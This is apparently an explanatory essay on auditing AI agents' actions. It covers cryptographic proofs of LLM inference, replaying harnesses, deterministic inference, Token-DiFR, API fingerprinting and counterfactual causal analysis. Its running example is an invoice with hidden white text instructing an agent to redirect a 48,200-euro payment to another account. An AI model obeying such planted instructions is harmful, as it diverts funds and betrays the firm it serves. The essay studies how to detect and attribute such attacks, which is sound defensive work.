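*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al.) describes how a decision-maker can prove that it followed a rule fixed in advance, without publishing the rule or asking anyone to trust its machines. Suppose a tax authority uses a secret rule to choose whom to audit. Before it makes any decisions, it publishes a cryptographic commitment to the rule, which keeps the rule hidden but prevents the authority from swapping it for another later.

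After each decision, the authority gives the taxpayer a zero-knowledge proof. It proves mathematically that the rule the authority committed to, applied to this taxpayer's data, led to this outcome, and it reveals nothing else about the rule. A court with the power to inspect the rule can order the authority to disclose it and check that it matches the commitment. If the rule involves chance, the authority also commits to the random seed, and an outside party contributes to the seed so that the authority cannot choose one that gives the result it wants.

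A language model with fixed weights is also a rule of this kind, though with billions of numbers. A provider would prove that the model produced an output as follows.

1. The provider commits to the weights. It does this once for each model and publishes the commitment.
2. Software translates the model's computation into arithmetic constraints, which are equations between whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. The matrix multiplications that make up most of the work translate directly. Fractions don't, so most systems round them to a fixed number of digits. For functions such as the exponential, the provider proves that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table.
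3. The provider runs the model on the input, commits to the intermediate results, and computes a proof that all the equations hold.
4. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the output.

The auditor doesn't need the weights or a GPU. The proof can be short because a single random check can test a great many equations at once. Suppose the provider claims this product of two small matrices:

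| First matrix | Second matrix | Claimed product |
|---|---|---|
| 1  2 | 5  6 | 19  22 |
| 3  4 | 7  8 | **44**  50 |

The number in bold should be 43. The auditor picks two random numbers, r and s, and uses them to combine the columns of the product. The claimed bottom row gives 44r + 50s, while the correct one gives 43r + 50s. These are equal only if r is zero, so if the auditor picks r from a billion possible values, the chance of missing the error is one in a billion.

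The auditor can find the correct combination without multiplying the two matrices, by applying the second matrix to (r, s) and then the first matrix to the result. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the whole check takes about 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion. Proof systems such as zkLLM apply a more elaborate version of this idea to polynomials and also hide the weights.

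The provider must not be able to predict the random numbers. In an interactive proof, the auditor sends them during the exchange. This convinces the auditor, but a court might wonder whether the auditor and provider had agreed on the numbers beforehand. In a non-interactive proof, the provider has to derive the numbers by hashing its own earlier messages, so anyone can check the proof years later. A firm preparing for a dispute needs a non-interactive proof.

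### What the proofs have cost

Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, produced such proofs for models with up to 13 billion parameters (weights). For Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, the commitment took 986 seconds and the proof of one pass over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds. The proof was only 188 kilobytes, and checking it took about four seconds. Rounding raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, only from 6.520 to 6.528.

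The time depends heavily on the hardware and the software version. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Sun and colleagues reported 620 seconds, while *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) ran a later public release of zkLLM on artificial weights and, extrapolating from one layer, estimated 25.5 minutes for a 32-layer model.

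*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) presents a compiler that turns many kinds of neural network into proofs, including image models that zkLLM cannot handle. Proving Llama 2 7B on a single-token input took about 44 minutes on a server with 4 terabytes of memory, and checking the proof took another 100 seconds. ZKTorch is much slower than zkLLM, partly because it runs on ordinary processors.

Karvonen and colleagues repeat a calculation that zkLLM would need 23 days of commitment and 18 days of proving for a reply of 2,000 tokens. This is too pessimistic because it multiplies both times by 2,000. The provider commits to the weights only once per model, and the 803 seconds of proving already cover 2,048 tokens. Once a reply is complete, a single pass over the text recomputes the probabilities at every position, so one proof taking about a quarter of an hour could in principle cover the whole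 reply.

That proof would also have to cover the random choice of each token. Otherwise the provider could prove that it used the right model to calculate the probabilities, but not that it picked the tokens honestly. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) includes the random choices in its proof of a whole reply, but its tests used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of the model separately and links neighbouring layers through commitments, so that several machines can work at once. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 (128 numbers for each token), and the largest took 94 seconds. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with a width of 768, Wang projects 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, or about 14 minutes for all 12 layers. NanoZK replaces several functions with tables of 65,536 entries. In tests on three models, this changed perplexity by less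 than the experiment could detect.

### Checking only some of the layers

A provider can avoid nearly all of this work if the auditor is willing to check a sample. In *TensorCommitments* (2026), by Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, the provider commits to the internal values of every layer, and the auditor then picks some layers and checks a few values in each. With Llama 2 13B, this added 0.97% to the provider's time and took the auditor 12 milliseconds. The method detected 96.02% of the attacks in the researchers' tests, compared with the 100% they credit to zkLLM.

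Sampling is good at catching a provider that cheats all the time. If the provider has swapped the whole model, checking almost any layer will reveal it. Tampering confined to one layer is harder to find, since an auditor who checks 4 of 32 layers at random has a 12.5% chance of picking that layer. By Wang's formula, 20 such audits would have a 93% chance of catching a provider that tampers with one layer on every request.

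A thief needs to tamper with only one payment, and so would face the 12.5% risk only once. The auditor should therefore insist on a proof of every layer for the 48,200 euro payment. In any sampled audit, the layers must be chosen after the provider has committed to its values, because a provider that knew the choice beforehand could tamper with the other layers without being caught.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extended sampled proofs to a 70-billion-parameter model, but in a single run and with test parameters that the researchers generated themselves. In proof systems of this type, anyone who knows the secret numbers used to generate the parameters can forge proofs. ZKTorch also depends on keeping such numbers secret. The usual safeguard is to have many people generate the parameters together, so that nobody can recover the secret numbers as long as at least one participant is honest. zkLLM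 and NanoZK don't need this step.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* presents an even faster method, which commits to all the internal values of a run in 5.8 milliseconds. But its guarantee depends on "separability" assumptions about models instead of standard cryptographic assumptions.

### Proofs for large models in late 2026

Full proofs also take much less computation than they used to. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. It handles mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

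*Maverick* (2026) reports FlashProve's speed on Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 gigabytes. On one H100, FlashProve took 58.8 seconds to prove the next token after a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and checking the proof took about 21 seconds. That prompt is short for an invoice agent, whose rules, tool descriptions and invoice could easily total several thousand tokens.

*Sable* (2026) proves that an output came from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. The proving time works out to about 0.02 seconds per token. Per parameter and token, this is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, though part of the gain comes from a faster GPU. Sable doesn't yet hide the weights, so it suits open models better than closed ones.

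The table shows how much the tests differ.

| System | Largest model tested | Time to prove | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion parameters | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | Rounds numbers to fixed point |
| ZKTorch, 2025 | 7 billion | 2,645.5 s for one token | Rounds numbers to fixed point |
| NanoZK, 2026 | Single layers of width 128 | 94 s per layer | GPT-2 figures are projections; uses tables for some functions |
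| TensorCommitments, 2026 | 14 billion | About 0.1 s per run | Checks only sampled layers |
| FlashProve, 2026, as reported by *Maverick* | Llama 4, about 400 GB of weights | 58.8 s for the next token | Prompt of 1,024 tokens |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | About 0.02 s per token | Does not hide the weights |

Rounding the model's numbers for the proof can leave an honest provider unable to prove its own output in a dispute. If the provider served customers using ordinary floating-point numbers but proves a rounded version of the model, the two versions may choose different tokens when the leading candidates are nearly tied. Sable avoids this by specifying every rounding step, but the provider must run exactly that version for its customers too.

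In *Maverick*'s own method, the customer does the checking during the run, using numbers prepared in advance. The server only has to run the model, and for Llama 4 the customer stores 3.3 gigabytes instead of 400. This suits a firm that wants to protect itself against its provider. An outside auditor would probably find it less convincing, because a customer who knows the secret numbers used for the checks may be able to invent a record that passes them.

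A firm doesn't have to pay for a proof of every payment. If the provider keeps the weights, the context and the seed, it can wait to produce a proof until somebody disputes a payment. Even an hour of computing would cost little compared with the 48,200 euros at stake. The provider should still sign each reply when it sends it, so that it cannot pick a different reply to prove later.

A proof of inference covers only the model's part in the payment. It would be valid even if the input contained a forged invoice. The harness might also have changed the account number after the model replied, so the auditor needs evidence about the harness as well.

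| Method | What the auditor has to trust | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Signed release | The developer, its build system and its care of the key | The binary has not changed since the developer signed it |
| Reproducible build | The compiler, and that at least one builder is honest | The binary matches the published source |
| Wheeler's double compiling | That the other compiler has no matching hidden change | The compiler matches its own source |
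| Signed weights | The signer, and the machine that checks the files | The weights have not changed since the signer signed them |
| Remote attestation | The chip maker, and whoever has physical access to the machine | The machine started with the expected software |
| Signed API response | The provider that signs | The provider linked this reply to this request |
| Sampled proof of inference | The method's cryptography, and that any tampering touched the sampled layers | The sampled parts of the computation were correct, within the method's tolerance |
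| Full zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography, the software that checks the proof and, in some systems, whoever generated the parameters | The committed weights turn this input into this output, under the proof's rounding rules |

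## Re-running the agent and its model to check the output

An auditor can also check a computation by running it again. This requires a trusted copy of the software and a record of its inputs, but not the special hardware of attestation or the heavy computation of a zero-knowledge proof. For an ordinary program such as the harness, a second run should match the first exactly. A language model is harder to check because two runs on the same input can produce different text even without a bug or fraud.

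### Recording a program and replaying it

An ordinary program behaves the same way every time if it starts in the same state and receives the same inputs at the same points in its execution. To make a run repeatable, a recorder saves every input that could differ between runs, such as clock readings, network data and random numbers. An auditor can later start a reference copy in the same state, give it the recorded inputs and compare its outputs with the originals.

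*Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) shows how to check a program's output by re-running it when the machine's operator may be cheating. In the paper's setup, Alice relies on software that runs in a virtual machine on Bob's computer.

1. Bob's virtual machine monitor logs every message in and out, along with every input that the software could not have determined. Some inputs, such as hardware interrupts, can arrive at any moment, so the monitor logs the exact point in the program at which they arrived. It doesn't log reads from the disk, because Alice has her own copy of the disk's original contents.
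2. The log is a hash chain. Every message that Alice receives comes with a signed hash of the log, which she keeps as a checkpoint.
3. To audit Bob, Alice asks for the log and checks it against her signed hashes.
4. She replays the log on her reference copy. If the copy sends a different message, or asks for its inputs in a different order, the audit reports a fault.

Alice doesn't have to trust the monitor. Bob can tamper with it, but he can't change the messages she already has. If the genuine software could not have sent those messages, no log he invents will make the replay succeed. Alice can also give the evidence to a third party, who can repeat the audit without trusting either of them.

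The researchers tested the method on cheating in Counterstrike, an online shooting game. They downloaded 26 cheats from internet forums and found that each had to be installed inside the virtual machine, so replaying the game on a clean copy would expose it. They ran four of the cheats, and the audits caught the cheater each time and cleared the honest players. Replay detects some kinds of cheat no matter how they are written. If a player has unlimited ammunition, for example, the clean copy runs out of bullets while the log shows more shots.

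Recording reduced the game's frame rate by 13%, from 158 to 137 frames per second, and added about 5 milliseconds to the network delay. The compressed log grew by 148 megabytes an hour. Replaying a 37-minute log took 33 minutes, because the replay could skip idle time.

Recording an invoice agent's harness should add less overhead, because the harness spends most of its time waiting for the model and the tools. The model's replies come from another machine, so they count as inputs, as do emails and tool results. During the replay, the approved harness receives the bank's recorded confirmation and makes no new payment. Suppose the model's recorded reply specifies a payment to the supplier's old account, ending in 2096, but the bank received a request to pay the account ending in 7731. On replay, the approved harness would request payment to the account ending in 2096, which shows that something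 other than the approved harness changed the number.

Haeberlen and colleagues also let Alice save time by replaying only part of a log, starting from a saved snapshot of the machine. But a fault in a part she skips can permanently alter the machine's state, and later parts will then replay without any discrepancy. The account number for the 48,200 euro payment changed the day before the payment, so an auditor who replays only the day of the payment starts from a supplier file that already contains the new number and finds no discrepancy.

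Replay also can't show the source of inputs that don't come over the network. A player could run an aiming program on a second machine and feed its movements into the first through the USB port, and replay wouldn't distinguish them from the player's own. Similarly, replay can't show whether the clerk or a colleague typed an instruction at the clerk's keyboard.

### Why two honest runs of a model differ

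A language model's temperature setting controls how much chance affects its choice of tokens. At temperature zero, the serving software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same reply. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the open model Qwen3-235B gave 80 different replies when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Each new token depends on the ones before it, so a single different choice can change the rest of the text.

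The differences come from rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of addition affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

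Thinking Machines Lab found that the order of the additions varies when a language model runs because the number of requests on the server varies. The server processes many requests together in a batch, and the software splits up the additions differently for large and small batches to keep the GPU's processors busy. A customer's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The same multiplication on the same GPU gives exactly the same bits every time, so the variation doesn't come from processors finishing at unpredictable times, as many people assume.

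Rerunning a model can change its answer as well as its wording. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server running SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, and its answers to 33 of 1,319 school-level maths problems changed. So if an auditor reruns the invoice agent's model and gets a different decision, that alone is not evidence of fraud.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

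The programs that do a GPU's arithmetic are called kernels. Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. On a smaller model, these kernels slowed a job from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some improvements.

The slowdown from running a model deterministically depends heavily on the setup. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), SGLang's developers reduced the overhead to about 34%. Xin and colleagues measured much larger slowdowns on models spread over four GPUs, where SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per token as its standard mode. For vLLM, another popular serving program, the range was 2.83 to 10.3 times.

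Much of that delay is avoidable. Many fast kernels already give the same result whatever the batch, but the serving software switches between kernels depending on the batch, and two kernels may round the same sum differently. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, finds the few values that determine this choice and fixes them before the server starts. With Detent, each token took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as in the standard mode.

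Other designs make output repeatable with different tradeoffs. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape so that the server can keep its ordinary fast kernels. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size for each deployment. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text the fast way, checks it and redoes any part that doesn't match the repeatable result. Its overhead depends on how much of the traffic needs to be repeatable, so it would suit a firm that wants to replay payment requests but not email summaries.

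Repeatable inference is still optional in late 2026. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page lists support for recent Nvidia GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware, but users have to switch the feature on. A firm that buys a closed model through an API can't switch it on itself.

Even with these kernels, an exact rerun needs the same serving software and the same type of GPU. With Detent, it also needs the same fixed values. A firm that wants exact reruns should log all of these along with the seed.

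### Token-DiFR, step by step

Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR for the usual case, in which the provider's hardware or software differs from the auditor's. It measures how far each token in a reply is from the one a trusted copy of the model would have picked with the same seed, and it tolerates small differences.

The method relies on how the serving software makes its random choices. The model first gives every possible token a number called a logit, which is higher for more probable tokens. With a technique called Gumbel-Max sampling, which vLLM uses, the software then adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total:

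total for token i = l[i] + T g[i]

Here l[i] is the logit, T is the temperature and g[i] is noise drawn from the Gumbel distribution. This picks each token with exactly the right probability. The noise is generated from the seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce it.

To check a reply, the verifier gives the reference model the original context and the entire reply in one pass. This yields the logits at every position, and it is typically three to five times faster than generating the text. Because the reference follows the provider's own tokens, one harmless mismatch doesn't throw off the comparison for the rest of the reply. At each position, the verifier works out its own choice, v, and compares it with the token that the provider claims, c:

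score = (l[v] + T g[v]) − (l[c] + T g[c])

The score is zero if the tokens are the same. Otherwise it shows by how much the claimed token lost.

Suppose the model has a vocabulary of three tokens and has to fill in the account number for the payment. The temperature is 1.

| Token | Probability | Logit, l | Noise from the seed, g | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2096 | 84% | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 7731 | 11% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
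| hold | 4% | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The verifier picks 2096. If the provider's reply has 7731, the score is 3.2 − 2.1 = 1.1. Knowing the seed, the auditor can tell that 7731 is wrong. Without the seed, the auditor could say only that 7731 was unlikely, and outcomes with an 11% chance happen often.

Suppose a different seed gives 2096 a noise of 0.10 and 7731 a noise of 2.08. The totals are nearly tied, at 3.10 and 3.08. If rounding on an honest provider's GPU makes the logits 2.99 and 1.02, the provider's totals are 3.09 and 3.10, and it picks 7731. The verifier still picks 2096, but the score is only 0.02. Rounding differences usually produce small scores like this one.

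Serving software often rules out very improbable tokens before it chooses one. If the verifier has ruled out the claimed token, that token's score is infinite, so the verifier limits every score to a maximum. This limit, called clipping, keeps a few extreme values from dominating the result. The verifier then averages the scores over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold, which it sets beforehand by scoring text from runs known to be honest.

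Some serving programs instead choose a token by drawing one random number and using it to pick from the list of probabilities. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) adapted the score to these programs in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. The verifier has to know which technique the provider uses. Rinberg and colleagues also recommend running the check on a separate, isolated server, so that an intruder who takes over the machine generating the replies does not also control the check.

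### What the method detected

Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on three open models, with hundreds of thousands of tokens for each setup. In most honest runs, the verifier and the provider chose the same token 98% to 99% of the time. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B, agreement fell to 97% when the provider used an older type of GPU and to 95% when it used different serving software.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the verifier and the provider agreed on 76% to 85% of tokens even with the wrong seed. The model assigns a probability close to 1 to most of the tokens it generates, so those tokens usually match whatever the seed. The size of the disagreements therefore matters more than their number.

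The researchers then introduced faults on purpose. One was 4-bit quantization, which stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 and makes the model cheaper to run but less accurate. Another stored the model's working memory of earlier tokens at 8-bit precision. The table shows how well the average score separated faulty runs of Qwen3-30B from honest ones on several hardware setups. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

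| Tokens averaged | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit working memory | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The wrong-seed column matters most for fraud. If an insider reruns the model until it accepts the doubtful account number, then claims that reply came from the original seed, about 100 tokens are enough to expose the lie.

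The small change in temperature was hard to detect because honest runs on different GPUs already varied by about as much. When the verifier used the same GPU type, serving software and division of work between GPUs as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this change.

The researchers also simulated a bug that ignored the model's logits for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the top 2 or the top 32 candidates. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method detected both versions in fairly small samples. With Qwen3-30B on mixed hardware, the average score didn't reveal the top-2 version, but counting only the most extreme scores separated buggy from correct output perfectly with 10,000 tokens. A provider looking for unknown bugs should therefore compute several statistics from the same scores.

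A simpler check, which needs no seed, measures how unlikely the text's tokens are, on average, under the reference model. A cheating provider can defeat this check by running a cheaper model at a slightly lower temperature, which makes its tokens more likely. In the researchers' test, the simpler check then did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the cheaper model.

In November 2025 the researchers tried the method on five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B to the public. They scored about 500,000 tokens per company at temperature zero, which requires no seed. Groq's replies were close to the full-precision reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Replies from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. A high divergence score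 therefore shows that the setup differs from the reference, but not why. A dishonest provider could also evade this test by running the proper model only for requests at temperature zero.

### Text the model could have written

A verifier can learn more from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, than from its tokens. Activations change slightly whenever the weights or the arithmetic change, even if the chosen token stays the same. The provider can save a compressed sample of them, called an activation fingerprint, with each reply. The verifier can then rerun the model on the same text and compare its activations with the fingerprint.

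A method called TOPLOC saves the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer. Karvonen and colleagues' alternative, Activation-DiFR, multiplies all the activations by a random matrix that both sides know. This reduces thousands of numbers to a few while roughly preserving the distances between different sets of activations. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

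Activation fingerprints prove that the model processed a text, but not that it wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues call the first property "reconstructability" and the second "generation authenticity". A dishonest employee at the provider could type a payment request for the account ending in 7731, run the genuine model over it and save the genuine activations, and the fingerprints would match perfectly.

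Token-DiFR comes closer to proving authorship, because the typed number also has to be the one the seed selects. This works only if the provider couldn't choose the seed. In the three-token example, 7731 has an 11% chance of being selected, so an employee who could try different seeds would find one that selects it after about nine attempts on average.

### Tests that need only an API

Customers of closed models don't have the weights or activations, but they can still test whether an endpoint, the address that answers their requests, serves the advertised model. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) does this by asking models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100. The answers are not truly random, and each model's are skewed differently. In 30 attempts, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53.

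Bruckner put ten such questions in four languages to 165 models, which took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44. A customer can check an endpoint by comparing its answers with those of a deployment they trust. With all 40 combinations of question and language, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. With eight combinations, or about 120 requests, the equal error rate was 10.6%.

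The test also compared 34 pairs of companies that claimed to serve the same model. In ten pairs, the two companies' answers differed more than the answers from the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner notes that innocent causes, such as updated weights or permitted quantization, can produce such gaps. The method cannot test models that always reason before answering, because it needs an immediate answer.

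This is a cheap way for the invoice firm to monitor a reseller. But it can't show which model generated the request for 48,200 euros, since the reseller might have used a different model for that one request.

| Check | What the checker needs | What a match supports |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | The weights, context and seed, with the same software and GPU type | The approved setup produces exactly this reply |
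| Token-DiFR | The weights, context and seed | The sampled replies came from the specified model and settings |
| Activation fingerprints | The weights, context and data saved during the run | The specified model processed this text |
| One-word questions | API access and a trusted deployment | The endpoint usually serves the claimed model |

### Serving bugs that went unnoticed for weeks

The three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 show why a provider might want to run such checks on itself. The first appeared on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong type of server. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made this much worse. About 30% of the people using its coding agent had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. After that, later messages in the same conversation were likely to go to the wrong servers too, so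 some people had constant trouble while others had none.

In December 2024 engineers noticed that the bug sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero on Google's TPU chips, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to two parts of the calculation that used different precision and ranked different tokens highest. In late August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding another bug in a fast approximate search for the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the search sometimes returned completely wrong results.

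Anthropic's usual tests missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. The company rolled back or fixed the faults on its own service between 2 and 16 September. It could not reproduce the search bug on Sonnet 4, one of the models that may have been affected, but rolled back the change there as a precaution. It has since switched to an exact search and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service.

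Token-DiFR looks well suited to catching the dropped-token bug. If the software removed 2096 from the three-token example, it would pick 7731, with a score of 1.1. The routing error would have been harder to find at first because it affected few requests. A provider that rechecked 500 random replies would have had a 98% chance of including at least one misrouted reply. It would have had to score each reply separately, though, because averaging all 500 scores could hide the bad ones.

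Catching the bug would also have depended on the choice of reference. Anthropic found that the faulty search returned correct results on ordinary processors. A reference run on those processors would have exposed the bug, while one that used the same TPU software and batch sizes might have repeated it. But matching hardware makes Token-DiFR sensitive to small deviations. A provider that can afford two references should keep one that closely matches its servers and another that shares as little with them as possible.

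### When a match is misleading

A rerun can't reveal a bug that is also in the reference. For example, a bug made Anthropic's coding agent lose its earlier reasoning. Rerunning the model on the shortened context would not have revealed the bug. Replaying the released harness would also have produced a match, because it would have dropped the reasoning at the same point. An auditor would have needed an earlier version of the harness to see the difference.

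A check of the average score can also miss a single altered decision. If somebody changes only the account number in a 300-token reply, and that number counts as one token with a score of 1.1, the average rises by less than 0.004. Honest runs of Qwen3-30B on the older GPUs averaged about 0.02, so the altered reply would pass easily.

The auditor can do better by deciding beforehand to check the tokens of the account number. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B on the reference hardware, fewer than two tokens in a thousand scored 1.1 or higher. Mismatches should be even rarer when the model is copying a number from its context, because it then assigns nearly all the probability to a single choice for each digit. But Karvonen and colleagues designed their tests for recurring faults, so an auditor who wanted to rely on one token would first have to measure how often honest runs produce mismatches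 on such tokens.

Whoever does the check also needs the model's weights. For a closed model, that usually means the provider checks itself or gives an outside auditor access. Many providers speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a way to verify output produced this way, but they didn't test it. The provider would have to record how it chose each token.

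Finally, the auditor needs the true context. If the firm supplies an edited version, an honest reply may look wrong or a manipulated one may look right, so the auditor should compare the context with the provider's own copy. If a hidden instruction in the invoice caused the payment, a correct rerun will follow the same instruction and match the original output. The auditor has to run the model again without the instruction to see what it did.

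## Finding out whether a malicious input caused the action

Suppose the earlier checks all pass, so the record is complete, the clerk gave the instruction, and a rerun of the approved model reproduces the original output. The auditor then copies the text out of the supplier's invoice and finds a line of white text with an instruction for the agent to switch the supplier to the account ending in 7731. The agent may have followed that instruction, or it may have taken the account number from an ordinary email about new bank details.

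The usual test of causal influence is to ask whether the agent would have made this payment if the line had not been there. To answer that, the auditor has to replay the agent.

### Replaying the agent with and without the line

The auditor restores the harness and the supplier file to their state just before the agent opened the invoice, which was the day before the payment, and connects them to a simulated bank. The agent then runs 100 times with the original invoice and 100 times with the white line deleted, making fresh random choices each time. Suppose it pays the account ending in 7731 in 62 of the runs with the white line and in one of the runs without it.

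*ReplayRCA* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent's own actions. The software repeats every recorded action up to the chosen step and checks that each result matches the record byte for byte. It then substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue. It also replays the original action from the same point as a comparison, called a placebo, because an agent that gets a second try may do better by luck. In the invoice test, the 100 runs with the line intact are the placebo. The auditor should also delete a harmless line of similar length to check whether any small edit changes the result.

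ReplayRCA works in simulated environments that always respond the same way. A real firm's environment is harder to restore. If the auditor reruns the agent without the white line, the agent might email the supplier to ask about the account, and no recorded reply exists. The auditor would have to invent a reply, and the result may depend on it.

In the replays, the line raises the chance of this payment from about 1% to about 62%. These rates describe many runs, but the dispute concerns one. A run's random choices determine what the agent would do with the line and what it would do without it. About 62% of the possible sets of choices lead to the payment with the line, and about 1% do without it. So of every 62 runs with the line that end in payment, at most about one would have ended in payment without it. The chance that the line made the difference in the disputed run is therefore at least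 61/62, or about 98%.

With only 100 replays of each kind, the true rates could plausibly be 52% with the line and 5% without it, in which case up to one in ten of the payments made with the line might have happened anyway. The problem is bigger when the rates are closer together. If the agent had paid 40 times without the line, the chance that the line made the difference could be anything from 35% to 97%. More replays wouldn't narrow this range, because no replay shows both outcomes for the same random choices. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that two descriptions of a random process can give the same rates for every such test but different answers about what would have happened in a particular case.

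### Keeping the random choices of the disputed run

The auditor can go further by reusing the random choices from the disputed run. With Gumbel-Max sampling, this means deleting the white line, letting the model compute new logits, and adding the same noise to them as before. Suppose the model has to choose between two account numbers:

| Token | Noise in the disputed run | Logit with the line | Total | Logit without the line | Total |
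|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7731 | 0.9 | 0.5 | **1.4** | −4.6 | −3.7 |
| 2096 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 | **−0.3** |

These logits give 7731 a 62% chance with the line and a 1% chance without it. With the noise from the disputed run, the agent picks 7731 if the line is there and the old account if it isn't. In about one payment in 62, the noise would favour 7731 so strongly that the agent would pick it either way.

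Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this by storing the state of the random number generator at every token, which adds almost no computation. Ravfogel and colleagues' algorithm works when nobody stored the state. It draws noise values that would have produced the observed text, then generates the alternative text from them. Many values fit the same text, so the auditor gets a probability instead of a single answer.

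Both methods assume Gumbel-Max sampling. If the provider's software chose its tokens in another way, the same probabilities could lead to a different counterfactual, so the auditor has to find out which sampling method the software used. Gumbel-Max has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that the original token is still chosen unless another token has become relatively more likely. Chatzi and colleagues warn that this guarantee can fail when the software first rules out improbable tokens. They also cite work that disputes whether stability is always the right requirement.

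Another difficulty is that small edits can have large effects later in the text. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve and had it write the story again with the same noise. Both versions begin with the same words, but Lyra loses everything at the end, while Maeve is reunited with her lover. Each noise value is tied to a position in the text, so once the new version is a few words longer or shorter, the noise that originally helped choose an account number helps choose something else.

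The same token can also mean different things in different contexts. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in a game that picks option 2, which is to hide from a bear. In another scene, option 2 is to face a lion. Reusing the same random noise in the second scene makes the agent more likely to pick 2 again, although a cautious agent would not. The paper's method compares the meanings of actions, using categories such as cautious and courageous that a person or another model has to define. For a payment, the auditor can simply compare which account the agent would have paid.

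### When more than one passage is at work

A thief might plant the same instruction in the invoice and in the footer of an email. If either copy is enough to cause the action, deleting just one changes nothing, so the simple counterfactual test won't identify either as a cause.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" that handles such cases. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) compares three versions of it. In the newest, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

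1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing those facts would have prevented the outcome, possibly while holding some other facts as they actually were.
3. No smaller part of the set would satisfy the second condition.

If either of two instructions would have been enough to trigger the payment, only deleting both prevents it, so the pair is the cause and each instruction is part of it. The two older versions count each instruction as a cause in its own right. If the agent needed both passages, for example because one gave the number and the other told it to use the number, deleting either one prevents the payment, so each is a cause.

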